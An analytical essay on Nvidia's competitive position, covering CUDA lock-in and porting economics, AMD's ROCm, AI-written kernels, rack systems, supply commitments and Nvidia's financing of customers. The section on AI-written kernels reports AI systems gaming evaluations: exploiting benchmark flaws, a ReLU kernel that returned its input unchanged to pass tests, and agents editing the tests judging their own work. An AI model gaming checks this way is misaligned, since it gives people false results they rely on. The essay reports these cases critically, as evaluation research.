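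Most teams never write these kernels, since chip makers and open-source developers have already written them for standard attention. New designs are harder to support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model released in April 2026, alternates between three types of attention across its 43 layers. AMD says this and other features broke assumptions in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training code, when AMD engineers set out to train the model on MI355X chips. Nvidia's users faced some of the same work, so not all of it resulted from leaving Nvidia's platform.

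### When switching pays

Suppose a company spends S a year on chips, and another supplier's chips would do the same work for a fraction s less. Porting the software costs C, and the delay costs D in lost business. Over one year, switching pays if

sS > C + D.

Assume that leaving Nvidia's platform saves a buyer 30% of its annual spending and that porting its software costs $20 million. A buyer that spends $50 million a year would save $15 million in the first year, less than the cost of porting. At $5 billion a year, the saving would be $1.5 billion, or 75 times that cost. Ignoring delay, a buyer would need to spend about $67 million a year to recover the cost within a year. Larger buyers gain more because the porting cost depends on the software and does not grow in proportion to the number of chips running it.

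The saving recurs every year, which helps the smaller buyer. But the buyer also has to maintain two versions of its software, or at least keep up with a less familiar platform. If that costs $5 million a year, its net saving is $10 million a year and it takes two years to recover the cost of the port, by which time both suppliers will have newer chips.

The cost of delay does grow with the size of the buyer. Suppose new chips sit idle for d years while engineers port the software, and the lost use is worth what the company spends on chips over that time, so D = dS. Dividing through by S gives

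s > C/S + d.

For the $5 billion buyer, C/S is only 0.4%, so the result depends mostly on the delay. With a 30% saving, switching loses money in the first year if the delay exceeds about three and a half months. A sensible large buyer therefore ports its software to a few test machines before ordering the rest, and keeps its Nvidia chips running in the meantime.

Cloud companies that rent to smaller customers report demand consistent with this calculation. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, told The Information in 2026 that 99% of the demand his firm sees is for Nvidia GPUs. The few prospective customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. Executives at Lambda and CoreWeave also said they had no plans to adopt TPUs. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, the 90% would still be the better investment.

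These companies have reason to favor Nvidia, which is their largest supplier, a major investor in them and in some cases a customer. Their figures also omit customers who went straight to Google for TPUs, so 99% overstates Nvidia's share of demand from smaller companies. But Amazon, which has reason to promote its own chips, reached a similar view of the cause. Its internal documents describe CUDA as the main barrier to adoption of its Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to Business Insider reporting relayed by 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026).

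Robbins's argument also helps explain why the pattern persists. If a cloud company offers only Nvidia GPUs because its customers ask for them, small customers who come later cannot try other accelerators there.

### Compilers and PyTorch on TPUs

Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI, lets programmers write kernels in Python-like code. The programmer describes what happens to a block of data, and the compiler divides that work among the GPU's threads. Triton can generate code for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs. Koska (2026) argues in *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia's CUDA Moat* that teams can therefore move between them without rewriting anything.

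A kernel that runs on several chips may not run equally fast on all of them. Sereda and colleagues point out that chips differ in memory, bandwidth and communication costs, so the best version of a kernel often differs too. A block of data that just fits in one chip's fast memory may be too large for another's, or fill only half of it. Teams therefore keep most of the code and retune it for the new chip.

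In early 2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that CUDA would stop being the default software for machine learning because PyTorch and Triton were taking over the layers that programmers see. It was largely right about those layers, but Nvidia's sales still grew enormously. Programmers can stop writing CUDA and still get their best and most predictable results on Nvidia's chips.

TPUs have had a different problem. XLA works well with JAX, which Google's own researchers use, but most outside developers use PyTorch. For years they had to run it on TPUs through an add-on that behaved differently from ordinary PyTorch. Google is now working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to make PyTorch run natively on TPUs. Software support for alternative chips has advanced faster for inference than for training. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, already supports Nvidia, AMD and Intel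 chips as well as Trainium and TPUs. A company that serves a standard model through vLLM can leave most of the porting to vLLM's developers, which brings C close to zero.

### AMD's ROCm

ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source counterpart to CUDA, has improved a great deal from a low starting point. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD had no MI300X accelerators in PyTorch's automated test system before December 2024, so a change to PyTorch could break it on AMD's main AI chip without anyone noticing. AMD has since added them.

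Software alone can greatly change an AMD chip's performance. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that the output of each MI355X on one large Alibaba model increased by up to 19 times between February and May 2026. A company that wants to serve a new model in its first week has to use the early, slower software.

In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (July 2026) give AMD "a great chance of success" if it solves problems with its new server rack and its shortage of GPUs for testing. SemiAnalysis, where they work, had put AMD's chance at zero in its first article on the subject. They find that AMD now does well on a single server, while the competition has moved to inference across many servers. Operators increasingly process prompts on one group of GPUs, generate answers on another and spread the parts of a very large model across dozens more.

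AMD has working versions of each technique, but they don't yet work reliably together. When one combination was used to run the model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at once. An earlier form of the fault made the model produce fluent but wrong text and score zero, until AMD fixed it in June. Wrong answers that appear only under a particular load are much harder for a buyer to allow for than a slow kernel, which the buyer can measure and price.

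AMD will also have to redo some of its own work. Its next accelerator, the MI455X, uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so engineers must write and test kernels for both. Nvidia's Rubin generation is more similar to its predecessor, Blackwell.

### Rivals that build on CUDA

Another way to make leaving Nvidia's platform easier is to reuse existing CUDA code. AMD's programming language, HIP, copies CUDA's functions under slightly different names, so a tool can convert most of a program automatically. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, does the same with its MUSA platform.

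Other projects, such as ZLUDA, translate programs already compiled for Nvidia GPUs so that they run on other GPUs. A clause Nvidia added to its CUDA licence in 2021 forbids users from reverse-engineering the output of its tools to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. The clause applies to compiled output, so developers can still convert their own source code and compile it with AMD's tools. It matters most to a company that has only the compiled program.

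*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of how rivals use CUDA. It studies llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on personal computers, by examining the 7,681 code changes its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The program first ran on ordinary CPUs and now supports 17 kinds of hardware. About 800 of the changes concern the code for CUDA, against about 420 for Apple's Metal, 280 for Intel's SYCL and 130 for Huawei's CANN. Chinese developers still report serious problems with CANN, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

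The project's core team and outside contributors wrote most of the CUDA changes, while Nvidia's engineers wrote a minority. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and Moore Threads mostly reused the CUDA code for their chips by adding thin layers that replace each CUDA call with their own equivalent when a user compiles the program. Every improvement a volunteer makes to the CUDA code can then reach AMD's users too, with almost no extra work by AMD.

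The arrangement lets rivals use the best-maintained code with little work, but leaves CUDA as the standard they follow. When Nvidia adds a feature, they have to copy it or do without. Nvidia has also become active in Vulkan, an open alternative that works across vendors. The company made almost none of the Vulkan changes before late 2024, but about half by 2026. In one of them, an Nvidia engineer added support for a matrix feature found only on Nvidia's hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all vendors could follow.

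The number of changes measures programmers' effort, not use, but CUDA also leads in downloads, with 24% of the total, compared with 9% for Apple and 5.5% for AMD. The larger limitation is that llama.cpp runs mainly on personal machines, where Apple and Intel matter far more than they do in data centres.

However, AMD now builds on an Nvidia library in data centres too. The open-source library, NIXL, moves stored conversation data between servers. AMD used to maintain its own modified copy, but Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's maintainers accepted AMD's changes into the original in June 2026.

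### Kernels written by AI

Porting kernels requires scarce specialists, which makes it an attractive job for AI coding agents. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model got one Anthropic model working on AMD's MI355X in about three days, compared with up to 12 months for the usual approach (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote or converted nearly all the kernels.

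A footnote in the presentation, described by 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), limits the porting claim to processing prompts. The claim excludes training and generating answers, which is usually limited by memory. Anthropic said performance was usable but did not compare it with Nvidia's chips. Even so, if the three-day figure is roughly right, porting this quickly removes most of the delay that would trouble a large buyer. Anthropic now plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips.

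Other researchers report actual speed-ups on non-Nvidia chips. Sereda and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write Triton kernels for Intel's Arc B580, an inexpensive graphics card. One agent wrote each kernel and corrected it after failed tests, while a second studied performance measurements and suggested improvements. After five rounds on each of 37 problems, the kernels ran an average of 5.13 times as fast as the better of two standard PyTorch settings. For Amazon's Trainium, Hong's *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* reports speed-ups over hand-optimised code of 2.98 times for convolution and up to 1.36 times for a form of attention. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's own agent, GEAK, made the whole system about 21.8% faster by rewriting one set of matrix calculations on the MI355X.

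The gains were much smaller where Nvidia's engineers had already tuned the code. When Sereda and colleagues replaced three kernels in TensorRT-LLM on a B200, the total output of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model rose by 2.12%. One of the kernels ran up to 1.43 times as fast, but if a kernel takes 5% of the running time, that speed-up makes the whole program only about 1.5% faster. They also switched off Nvidia's automatic kernel selection to get repeatable measurements, so the gain in normal use could be different.

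The difference between 5.13 times and 2.12% reflects the existing software as much as the AI, because few people had tuned these operations for the Intel card. Part of the gain also came from doing the multiplications in 16-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. AI-written kernels therefore help most on the platforms that are furthest behind, which benefits Nvidia's rivals.

Several impressive results for AI-written GPU code have turned out to be wrong. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", but later analysis found that the system had exploited flaws in the evaluation. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems systematically using KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster replacement for PyTorch code. They tested seven models on Nvidia's H200 and took the best of five attempts at each task.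 Under the usual rules, code from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under stricter rules, its code ran only 0.88 times as fast.

Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison. The usual test ran PyTorch without a standard setting that sends matrix multiplications to the GPU's dedicated matrix units, which inflated the speed-up of any kernel that used them. The rest came from no longer counting kernels that cheated. For an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed and scored a speed-up of 374 times.

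Average speed-ups can mislead even when every kernel is legitimate. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports a mean speed-up of 22.2 times on Nvidia's A100 for one part of KernelBench, but a geometric mean of only 2.7. If nine out of ten kernels run twice as fast and the other runs 200 times as fast, the ordinary mean is 21.8 and the geometric mean is 3.2. The geometric mean is much closer to the speed-up a user would notice.

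The stricter KernelBench result is consistent with the successful ports. Its models, tested in May 2026, could not run their code, see the errors and try again, as the agents at Anthropic and AMD could. Their code was also measured against Nvidia's own libraries, whereas ported code only has to be fast enough to make a cheaper chip worthwhile. But cheating is a concern in both cases. AMD had to stop GEAK's agents from editing the tests used to evaluate their work, and another AMD tool checks for programs that simply print "PASS". Checking the kernels may account for much of the remaining cost of a port.

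### Do Nvidia's tools improve as fast?

Shan and colleagues conclude from their own use of agents that writing and testing software "is not the moat it was last year". Jeremy Nixon, the founder of the start-up Infinity, says that his company's agents rebuilt a CUDA-like software stack for the chip company d-Matrix in 10 hours. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip maker Rebellions argues that CUDA no longer matters in inference, where customers care about the cost of each answer. Nixon and Choy both have a commercial interest in these claims, and a stack built in 10 hours hasn't had the years of customer use that expose rare faults.

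Nvidia has access to the same agents. Ankit Patel, who runs its developer programme, says the company uses them to develop CUDA faster and test it on a larger scale. When the Chinese company MiniMax released its M3 model in 2026, AMD took an early lead in serving it, but by AMD's own account "NVIDIA caught up fast".

AI coding agents may even give an advantage to the company with more hardware. Each agent needs GPUs to run and time its code, and one engineer may direct dozens of agents at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity. AMD's engineers complain that managers keep moving their test machines. Agents have also learned from far more CUDA code than code for any other platform. But AMD publishes the source code for its compiler and most of its kernels, so agents can read and repair it.

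The two views are compatible because agents reduce the porting cost C, while faster Nvidia software reduces the saving s. Suppose a rival's chip costs 60% as much as Nvidia's and does 85% as much work. Its cost per unit of work is 0.60 / 0.85, or 71% of Nvidia's, a saving of 29%. If Nvidia's software then becomes 25% faster and the rival's doesn't improve, the rival's chip does only 68% as much work as Nvidia's and the saving falls to 12%. For a buyer spending $5 billion a year, this cuts the yearly saving from almost $1.5 billion to about $600 million, and even eliminating a $20 million porting bill would not make up the difference.

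The cost of porting software matters more for small buyers. If agents cut it from $20 million to $2 million, a buyer saving 30% would break even at less than $7 million of yearly spending, down from $67 million. Switching would then save money for many of the companies that now rent only Nvidia GPUs, provided that a cloud company near them offers an alternative.

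## Complete systems and the contest for manufacturing capacity

A buyer whose software runs on another company's chips still needs thousands of them, linked well enough to work as one machine. Nvidia sells the links along with its chips, and it has reserved much of the factory capacity its rivals also need.

### How a cluster divides a training run

A model with 70 billion weights is too large to train on one H100. Engineers might split each table of weights across a server's eight GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. They then give each server its own copy of the model and different text to train on, which is called data parallelism.

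Inside the server, each GPU computes only part of each sum, so the GPUs have to add their parts together twice in every layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, and that 1,024 GPUs work through 4 million tokens per step. Each GPU then sends about 290 gigabytes per step to the others in its server. Over NVLink, at 450 gigabytes a second, that takes about 0.6 seconds. At the 50 gigabytes a second available between servers, it would take almost 6 seconds, and the GPUs would spend most of that time waiting because the next calculation needs the completed sums.

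The arithmetic itself takes

T = 6PB / (NFu),

where P is the number of weights, B the tokens per step, N the number of GPUs, F the peak speed of each and u the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The 6 counts two operations per weight and token on the way forward and four on the way back. If the GPUs reach 40% of their peak, T is about 4.1 seconds.

At the end of the step, all the servers average their corrections to the weights. Each GPU holds an eighth of the 140 gigabytes of corrections and sends about twice that share, or 35 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds over the links between servers. Engineers can schedule most of this transfer to happen while the GPUs are still computing.

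As the cluster grows, the arithmetic no longer takes long enough to hide all of the transfer time. With 8,192 GPUs and the same 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes only 0.5 seconds, but each GPU still has 35 gigabytes to send. The step therefore takes at least 0.7 seconds, and the processors idle for about a quarter of it. One link running at half speed could stretch the step to 1.4 seconds for all 8,192 GPUs, since none can begin the next step without the average. Engineers can lengthen the arithmetic by feeding in more text per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves each correction very little.

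Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which adds a more demanding kind of traffic between chips. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, which sit on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other in every layer. Eight closely linked GPUs are too few for the largest of these models, which is a large part of why vendors now compete with whole racks rather than single servers.

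### Three ways to link the chips

Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in one rack. AMD's Helios rack links 72 MI455X chips. Google groups its v7 TPUs, also known as Ironwood, into pods of up to 9,216 chips. The figures below are the companies' announced specifications, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios | TPU v7 pod |
|---|---|---|---|
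| Chips directly linked | 72 | 72 | 9,216 |
| Link speed per chip | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Layout | Switches | Switches | Links between neighbours |
| HBM per chip | 288 GB | 432 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed per chip | 22 TB/s | 19.6 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s |
| Total HBM | 20.7 TB | 31.1 TB | 1,770 TB |

Google's pod is 128 times as large as either rack, which suits the regular exchanges of data parallelism. It is weaker at the irregular traffic of a mixture-of-experts model. In a cube of 64 TPUs, four to a side, a message to a random chip crosses three links on average, so each chip can exchange this kind of data at only about 0.4 terabytes a second, a ninth of the speed in Nvidia's rack. Google's engineers can reduce the slowdown by placing sub-networks that exchange a lot of data close together. On Nvidia's system, a job that needs more than 72 GPUs has to use a slower network between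 racks.

On paper, AMD has matched Nvidia's links and offers 50% more memory. But Helios is AMD's first system of this kind, and Shan and colleagues listed problems with the rack among the obstacles AMD must overcome. Nvidia is on its third generation of 72-GPU racks. Huang recalled in FactSet's August transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), that the first generation forced the company to rework its supply chain and rewrite its software. Most of that experience concerns cooling, cabling and faults, which specification tables don't cover.

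Blackwood notes that cloud operators now have to weigh networking, memory, power, cooling and utilisation as well as GPU speed. This favours a supplier that designs all the parts together, and it gives Nvidia more to sell. According to FactSet, the company's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity has risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion about five years ago and $60 billion now, so Nvidia's share of the total has grown from roughly 60% to 67%.

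Huang said that customers can "mix and match" parts of Nvidia's systems, though most lack the skills or the desire to do so. The hyperscalers have the skills, and they can buy Ethernet switches from Broadcom and others. Complete systems therefore give Nvidia the greatest advantage with smaller clouds, governments and ordinary companies, which want a working data centre but have few engineers to assemble one.

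### A new system every year

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. A new accelerator usually takes two years or more to design and bring into production, so an entrant has to design its chip to compete with a product that Nvidia hasn't released yet. If Nvidia doubles the work its systems do per dollar each year, a chip designed to do three times as much per dollar as Nvidia's current systems will do 25% less than Nvidia's newest when it arrives two years later.

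The rate of improvement is hard to establish. Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the last Blackwell system. Each GPU's memory speed has not quite tripled, from 8 to 22 terabytes a second, so a 30-fold gain is possible only for workloads that suit the new system unusually well.

Nvidia's fast cycle helps it more if customers can install each new system easily, and so far they are getting quicker at it. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time that Blackwell racks took. By Shilov's account, Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, almost a fifth of data-centre revenue. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia's advantage was never the silicon but lies in the systems, software and supply chain around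 it. That goes too far, since slow chips would sell badly even in a well-wired rack, but a rival does have to match much more than the chip.

The yearly cycle has a drawback for Nvidia too, because each new generation leaves it less time to sell the parts it has already ordered for the old one.

### The same few factories

To finish an accelerator, a designer needs processor wafers, HBM and advanced packaging in the right proportions. The scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips, so a shortage of one input can hold back a rival that has plenty of the others.

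| Input | Largest supplier | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Leading-edge processor wafers | 92% made in Taiwan | Not calculated |

These figures come from Akimitsu's study, which has data as of July 2026 but uses 2025 market shares for these inputs. If three companies hold the whole memory market and the largest has 57%, an index of 4,174 means the other two have about 22% and 21%. A designer therefore has two substantial alternatives to the leading memory supplier, but almost none to the leading packaging supplier.

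Accelerator companies don't publish how much of this capacity they hold. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley analysts forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging in 2026, Broadcom about 15% (much of it for Google's TPUs), and AMD about 11%. That forecast predates the very large orders of 2026, so it is only a rough guide to current shares. No comparably clear breakdown exists for HBM or wafers.

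AMD and Nvidia compete more directly for memory than for processor manufacturing capacity. AMD makes the main processor dies of the MI455X on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while Nvidia uses 5- and 3-nanometre processes for the Vera Rubin system. The large amount of memory in AMD's design puts it at a disadvantage. The HBM in one Helios rack would be enough for 108 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

Memory has also become much more expensive. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show when a price rise matters. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. For gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, θ is tiny, so a price rise has little effect and the danger is losing the supply altogether. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up about two-thirds of component costs, so a 30% rise in its price raises those costs by about 20%.

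Every chip designer pays more for memory, but the same increase raises the cost of a cheaper chip by a larger percentage. An extra $2,000 of memory adds 5% to the cost of a $37,000 GPU and 17% to that of a $12,000 TPU. Nvidia can also pass the increase on to its customers. Kress expected the company's gross margin to recover to 72% to 73% in the fiscal year to January 2028, after price rises that take effect in its first quarter.

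### How Nvidia reserves capacity

A supplier that builds a new production line spends the money a year or more before it can sell anything the line makes, so it wants a customer to share the risk. The customer promises to buy a certain amount, or pays in advance, and in return receives a claim on the output. The customer may have to pay even if it no longer wants the parts.

New manufacturing capacity takes a long time to add. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full addition ready in the third quarter of 2028, so a rival that wants substrates from a new line in 2028 has to make a similar commitment soon. Nvidia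 is also expanding packaging with Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries, which reduces its dependence on TSMC but also takes up capacity at the obvious alternatives to TSMC.

Nvidia's total commitments of this kind stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of the finance chief's commentary. A year later they had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing of 17 November 2026. The $111 billion increase in that quarter was almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter.

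At that quarter's cost of goods sold, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of supply. But if Nvidia meets its forecasts, its revenue will be roughly $425 billion this fiscal year and 75% more in the next, and the goods it sells next year will cost around $205 billion. The commitments would then cover a little under two years, which is large but not absurd for a company whose suppliers need two years to expand.

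The contracts have also become longer. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay substantially all of its $50.3 billion by January 2027, according to the filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Kress now describes supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, although she said in August that the largest amounts fall in the first three years.

Whether these contracts leave rivals short depends on what Nvidia is buying. Reserving output from an existing line takes supply that someone else could have used, but a contract like the one with Kinsus pays for capacity that might not otherwise exist. Rivals then lose only to the extent that the new line uses up scarce tools, materials or engineers. Akimitsu cites the economists Rey and Tirole on foreclosure, in which a company that controls a bottleneck denies competitors access to it. Nvidia doesn't own TSMC or the memory makers, which have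 good reason to keep other large customers. Its contracts could still have a similar effect if they leave too little capacity for other buyers, even if Nvidia signed them only to meet its own demand.

In early 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for China. Demand for the chip disappeared, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter for H20 stock and purchase obligations. The charge helped push its inventory provisions for the first nine months of the fiscal year to $3.6 billion, from $876 million a year before, according to Game Industry Library. The charge is larger than the provisions because it also covers obligations to suppliers.

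A general fall in demand would be far more expensive. If Nvidia had no use for a fifth of what it has promised to buy, it would cost the company $78 billion, about equal to its operating income for the October quarter. Nvidia could probably delay some orders or use the capacity for other chips, so the final loss would be smaller. But its rivals could buy capacity cheaply while Nvidia was paying for more than it needed.

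### Does scarcity protect Nvidia?

When every company can sell all the accelerators it makes, market share depends on manufacturing capacity. If Nvidia holds 60% of the packaging capacity, its rivals can't use more than the other 40%, even if customers come to prefer their chips. A rival with a better chip can charge higher prices and will have a longer queue of orders, but it gains share only after it secures more capacity. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

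The opposite argument is based on the customers Nvidia can't serve. In August Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in the next fiscal year, while Nvidia now expects to have enough supply for 75%. The gap is worth about $105 billion, more than eight times what Google spent on TPUs in 2025. The real gap is probably smaller, because buyers in a shortage tend to order more than they need, hoping to receive enough.

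Waiting also changes the calculation of whether to switch. In the earlier formula, a buyer gains from switching in the first year if the saving s exceeds the porting cost C/S plus the delay d. If it would have to wait w years for Nvidia's chips, it avoids that wait by switching, and the condition becomes

s + w > C/S + d.

The buyer that spends $50 million a year and faces a porting cost of $20 million has a C/S of 0.4. If porting takes a little over a month and Nvidia's chips are six months away, that buyer roughly breaks even on a rival's chips that save it nothing. AI laboratories face even stronger pressure. Kress told investors that compute limits the laboratories' growth (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and a laboratory in that position has reason to take any chip it can make work.

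However, the formula assumes that the rival can deliver sooner. Its chips depend on the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's, so it can turn the unmet demand into sales only if it reserved capacity before the customers arrived. Reflecting this constraint, SiliconANGLE advises buyers to sign contracts that name a fallback in case the preferred system is late, and its example for Vera Rubin is Blackwell, another Nvidia product.

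The evidence so far favours protection only moderately. Epoch AI's data do not clearly show that Nvidia's share of computing power fell during the shortage. Amazon, which has its own accelerators, agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. But a preference for Nvidia's chips could also explain these facts, and Epoch AI's measure is slow to reflect changes.

The protection is also uneven. Google and Amazon can afford the same kind of long contracts that Nvidia signs, and they know they will use the chips. A start-up usually can't promise a supplier billions of dollars for 2028 before it has customers.

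A start-up can instead try to avoid the scarce inputs. Groq's inference chips need no HBM because they keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself. Each chip holds very little, so a large model needs many of them. Nvidia now sells these chips too, after a partnership with Groq. Huang describes them as an addition for services that need very fast answers and can accept lower throughput and a higher cost per token. He expects the vast majority of data centres to use Vera Rubin racks alone.

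## Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and antitrust scrutiny

Nvidia uses its profits to protect its lead in several ways. It made a $20 billion deal with Groq, and it also invests in its customers, guarantees their rent and promises to lease computing capacity they cannot sell. Antitrust authorities in the United States, China and Europe have asked whether some of its conduct keeps competitors out.

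### Investments in customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) reports that its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash over six months. In the same period it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and $45.3 billion on dividends and its own shares, and in June it borrowed $25 billion. By the end of July its stakes in other companies were worth about $99 billion, almost a third of its total assets, and it had promised to invest another $25 billion.

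The best-known recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, but the announced sums are a poor guide to what Nvidia has paid. In September 2025 Nvidia said it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. In November 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced that Anthropic would use Nvidia infrastructure for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt, and it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's July balance sheet combines its stakes in private companies, so it doesn't show what either holding was worth.

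### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of an OpenAI affiliate's lease obligations in Pike County, Ohio. This is its largest arrangement for OpenAI, and it requires no upfront payment from Nvidia. The developer, SB Energy, plans to build space there for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases.

| Payment | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction money | Lenders and investors | SB Energy | While it builds each phase |
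| Rent and power | OpenAI's affiliate | SB Energy | For 20 years after each phase opens |
| Chips and systems | OpenAI, or a company that buys them for it | Nvidia | As each phase fills |
| Guaranteed part of rent and power | Nvidia | SB Energy | Only after certain defaults by the tenant |

A developer usually borrows much of the cost of such a site, and the lenders want to know that the tenant can pay for 20 years. OpenAI is a young company that spends heavily, so Nvidia's guarantees make the loans safer. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

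The $105 billion total is a maximum. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on its phase begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028, so almost nothing should be in force today. The exposure will grow as phases open, and the guarantee on each phase will then shrink over the life of the lease.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia estimates for Vera Rubin, filling the site once would bring in about $170 billion. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of defaulting, and a default cost Nvidia half of the guarantee's maximum, the expected cost would be $5.25 billion, or about 3% of the sales. Nvidia would in effect be giving a small discount to close a very large site to its competitors. This calculation makes the deal look somewhat better than it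 is, because OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump that was also hurting Nvidia's other sales. Nvidia may also have won much of this business without the guarantee.

If the site grows, Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

### Promises to rent capacity back

Specialised AI clouds often borrow to buy GPUs before they know who will rent them. Nvidia reduces this risk through what it calls AI cloud agreements, in which a cloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity. The cloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia's obligation falls as other customers or its own researchers use the machines, and Nvidia sometimes receives a share of what the other customers pay.

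Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of equipment that cost Nvidia $250 million to produce, and Nvidia promises to rent up to $900 million of unsold capacity over five years. If the cloud company finds enough customers, Nvidia pays nothing and keeps a gross profit of $750 million. If it finds none, Nvidia pays the full $900 million and loses $150 million on the deal, minus the value of any use it makes of the computers. Nvidia would report the revenue at the time of the sale, but the loss would come years later.

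These promises totaled $36 billion in July, and Osmonbekov puts them at $32 billion for October. They are separate from the $29 billion that Nvidia has committed to cloud computing for its own AI models and self-driving software. Its guarantees outside Ohio rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October.

Nvidia also offers a milder form of credit by giving some large customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of sales, up from about 51 days in January.

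### Does Nvidia fund its own demand?

Critics call this circular financing. They say Nvidia gives a customer money, the customer spends it on GPUs, and both companies look healthier than they are. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand".

Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of shares in other companies over the nine months, when its revenue was about $294 billion. If all of that money had come back as orders, it would account for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue. The real proportion is probably lower, because AI developers also pay staff and buy other companies' chips. However, it could exceed a fifth, because a data-centre company can often borrow several dollars for each dollar it raises from shareholders, and Nvidia's guarantees support orders without any payment from Nvidia.

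Nvidia responds that its investments help pay for real demand. According to Fortune (2026), Huang argued in February that computing has gone through three changes: from CPUs to GPUs, from older machine learning to generative AI, and from generative AI to agents that carry out tasks. He said that lower costs and growing revenue had fully paid for the first two, but that agents would require new investment. In August, Nvidia (2026) added that one laboratory had driven construction a year earlier, but several were now expanding at once.

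Nvidia's customer list supports much of this reply. Hyperscalers, most of which earn large profits, account for more than half of its data-centre revenue. Kress also told analysts that Nvidia studies a customer's strength and plans closely before helping to finance a data centre. But the reply is weaker for the younger companies, which are the ones that need Nvidia's support.

Nvidia's financing of its customers mostly brings purchases forward if the people who use AI pay enough to cover its cost. Otherwise, it delays a fall in orders and makes that fall larger. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to new network companies in the late 1990s and lost a great deal of money when those customers failed.

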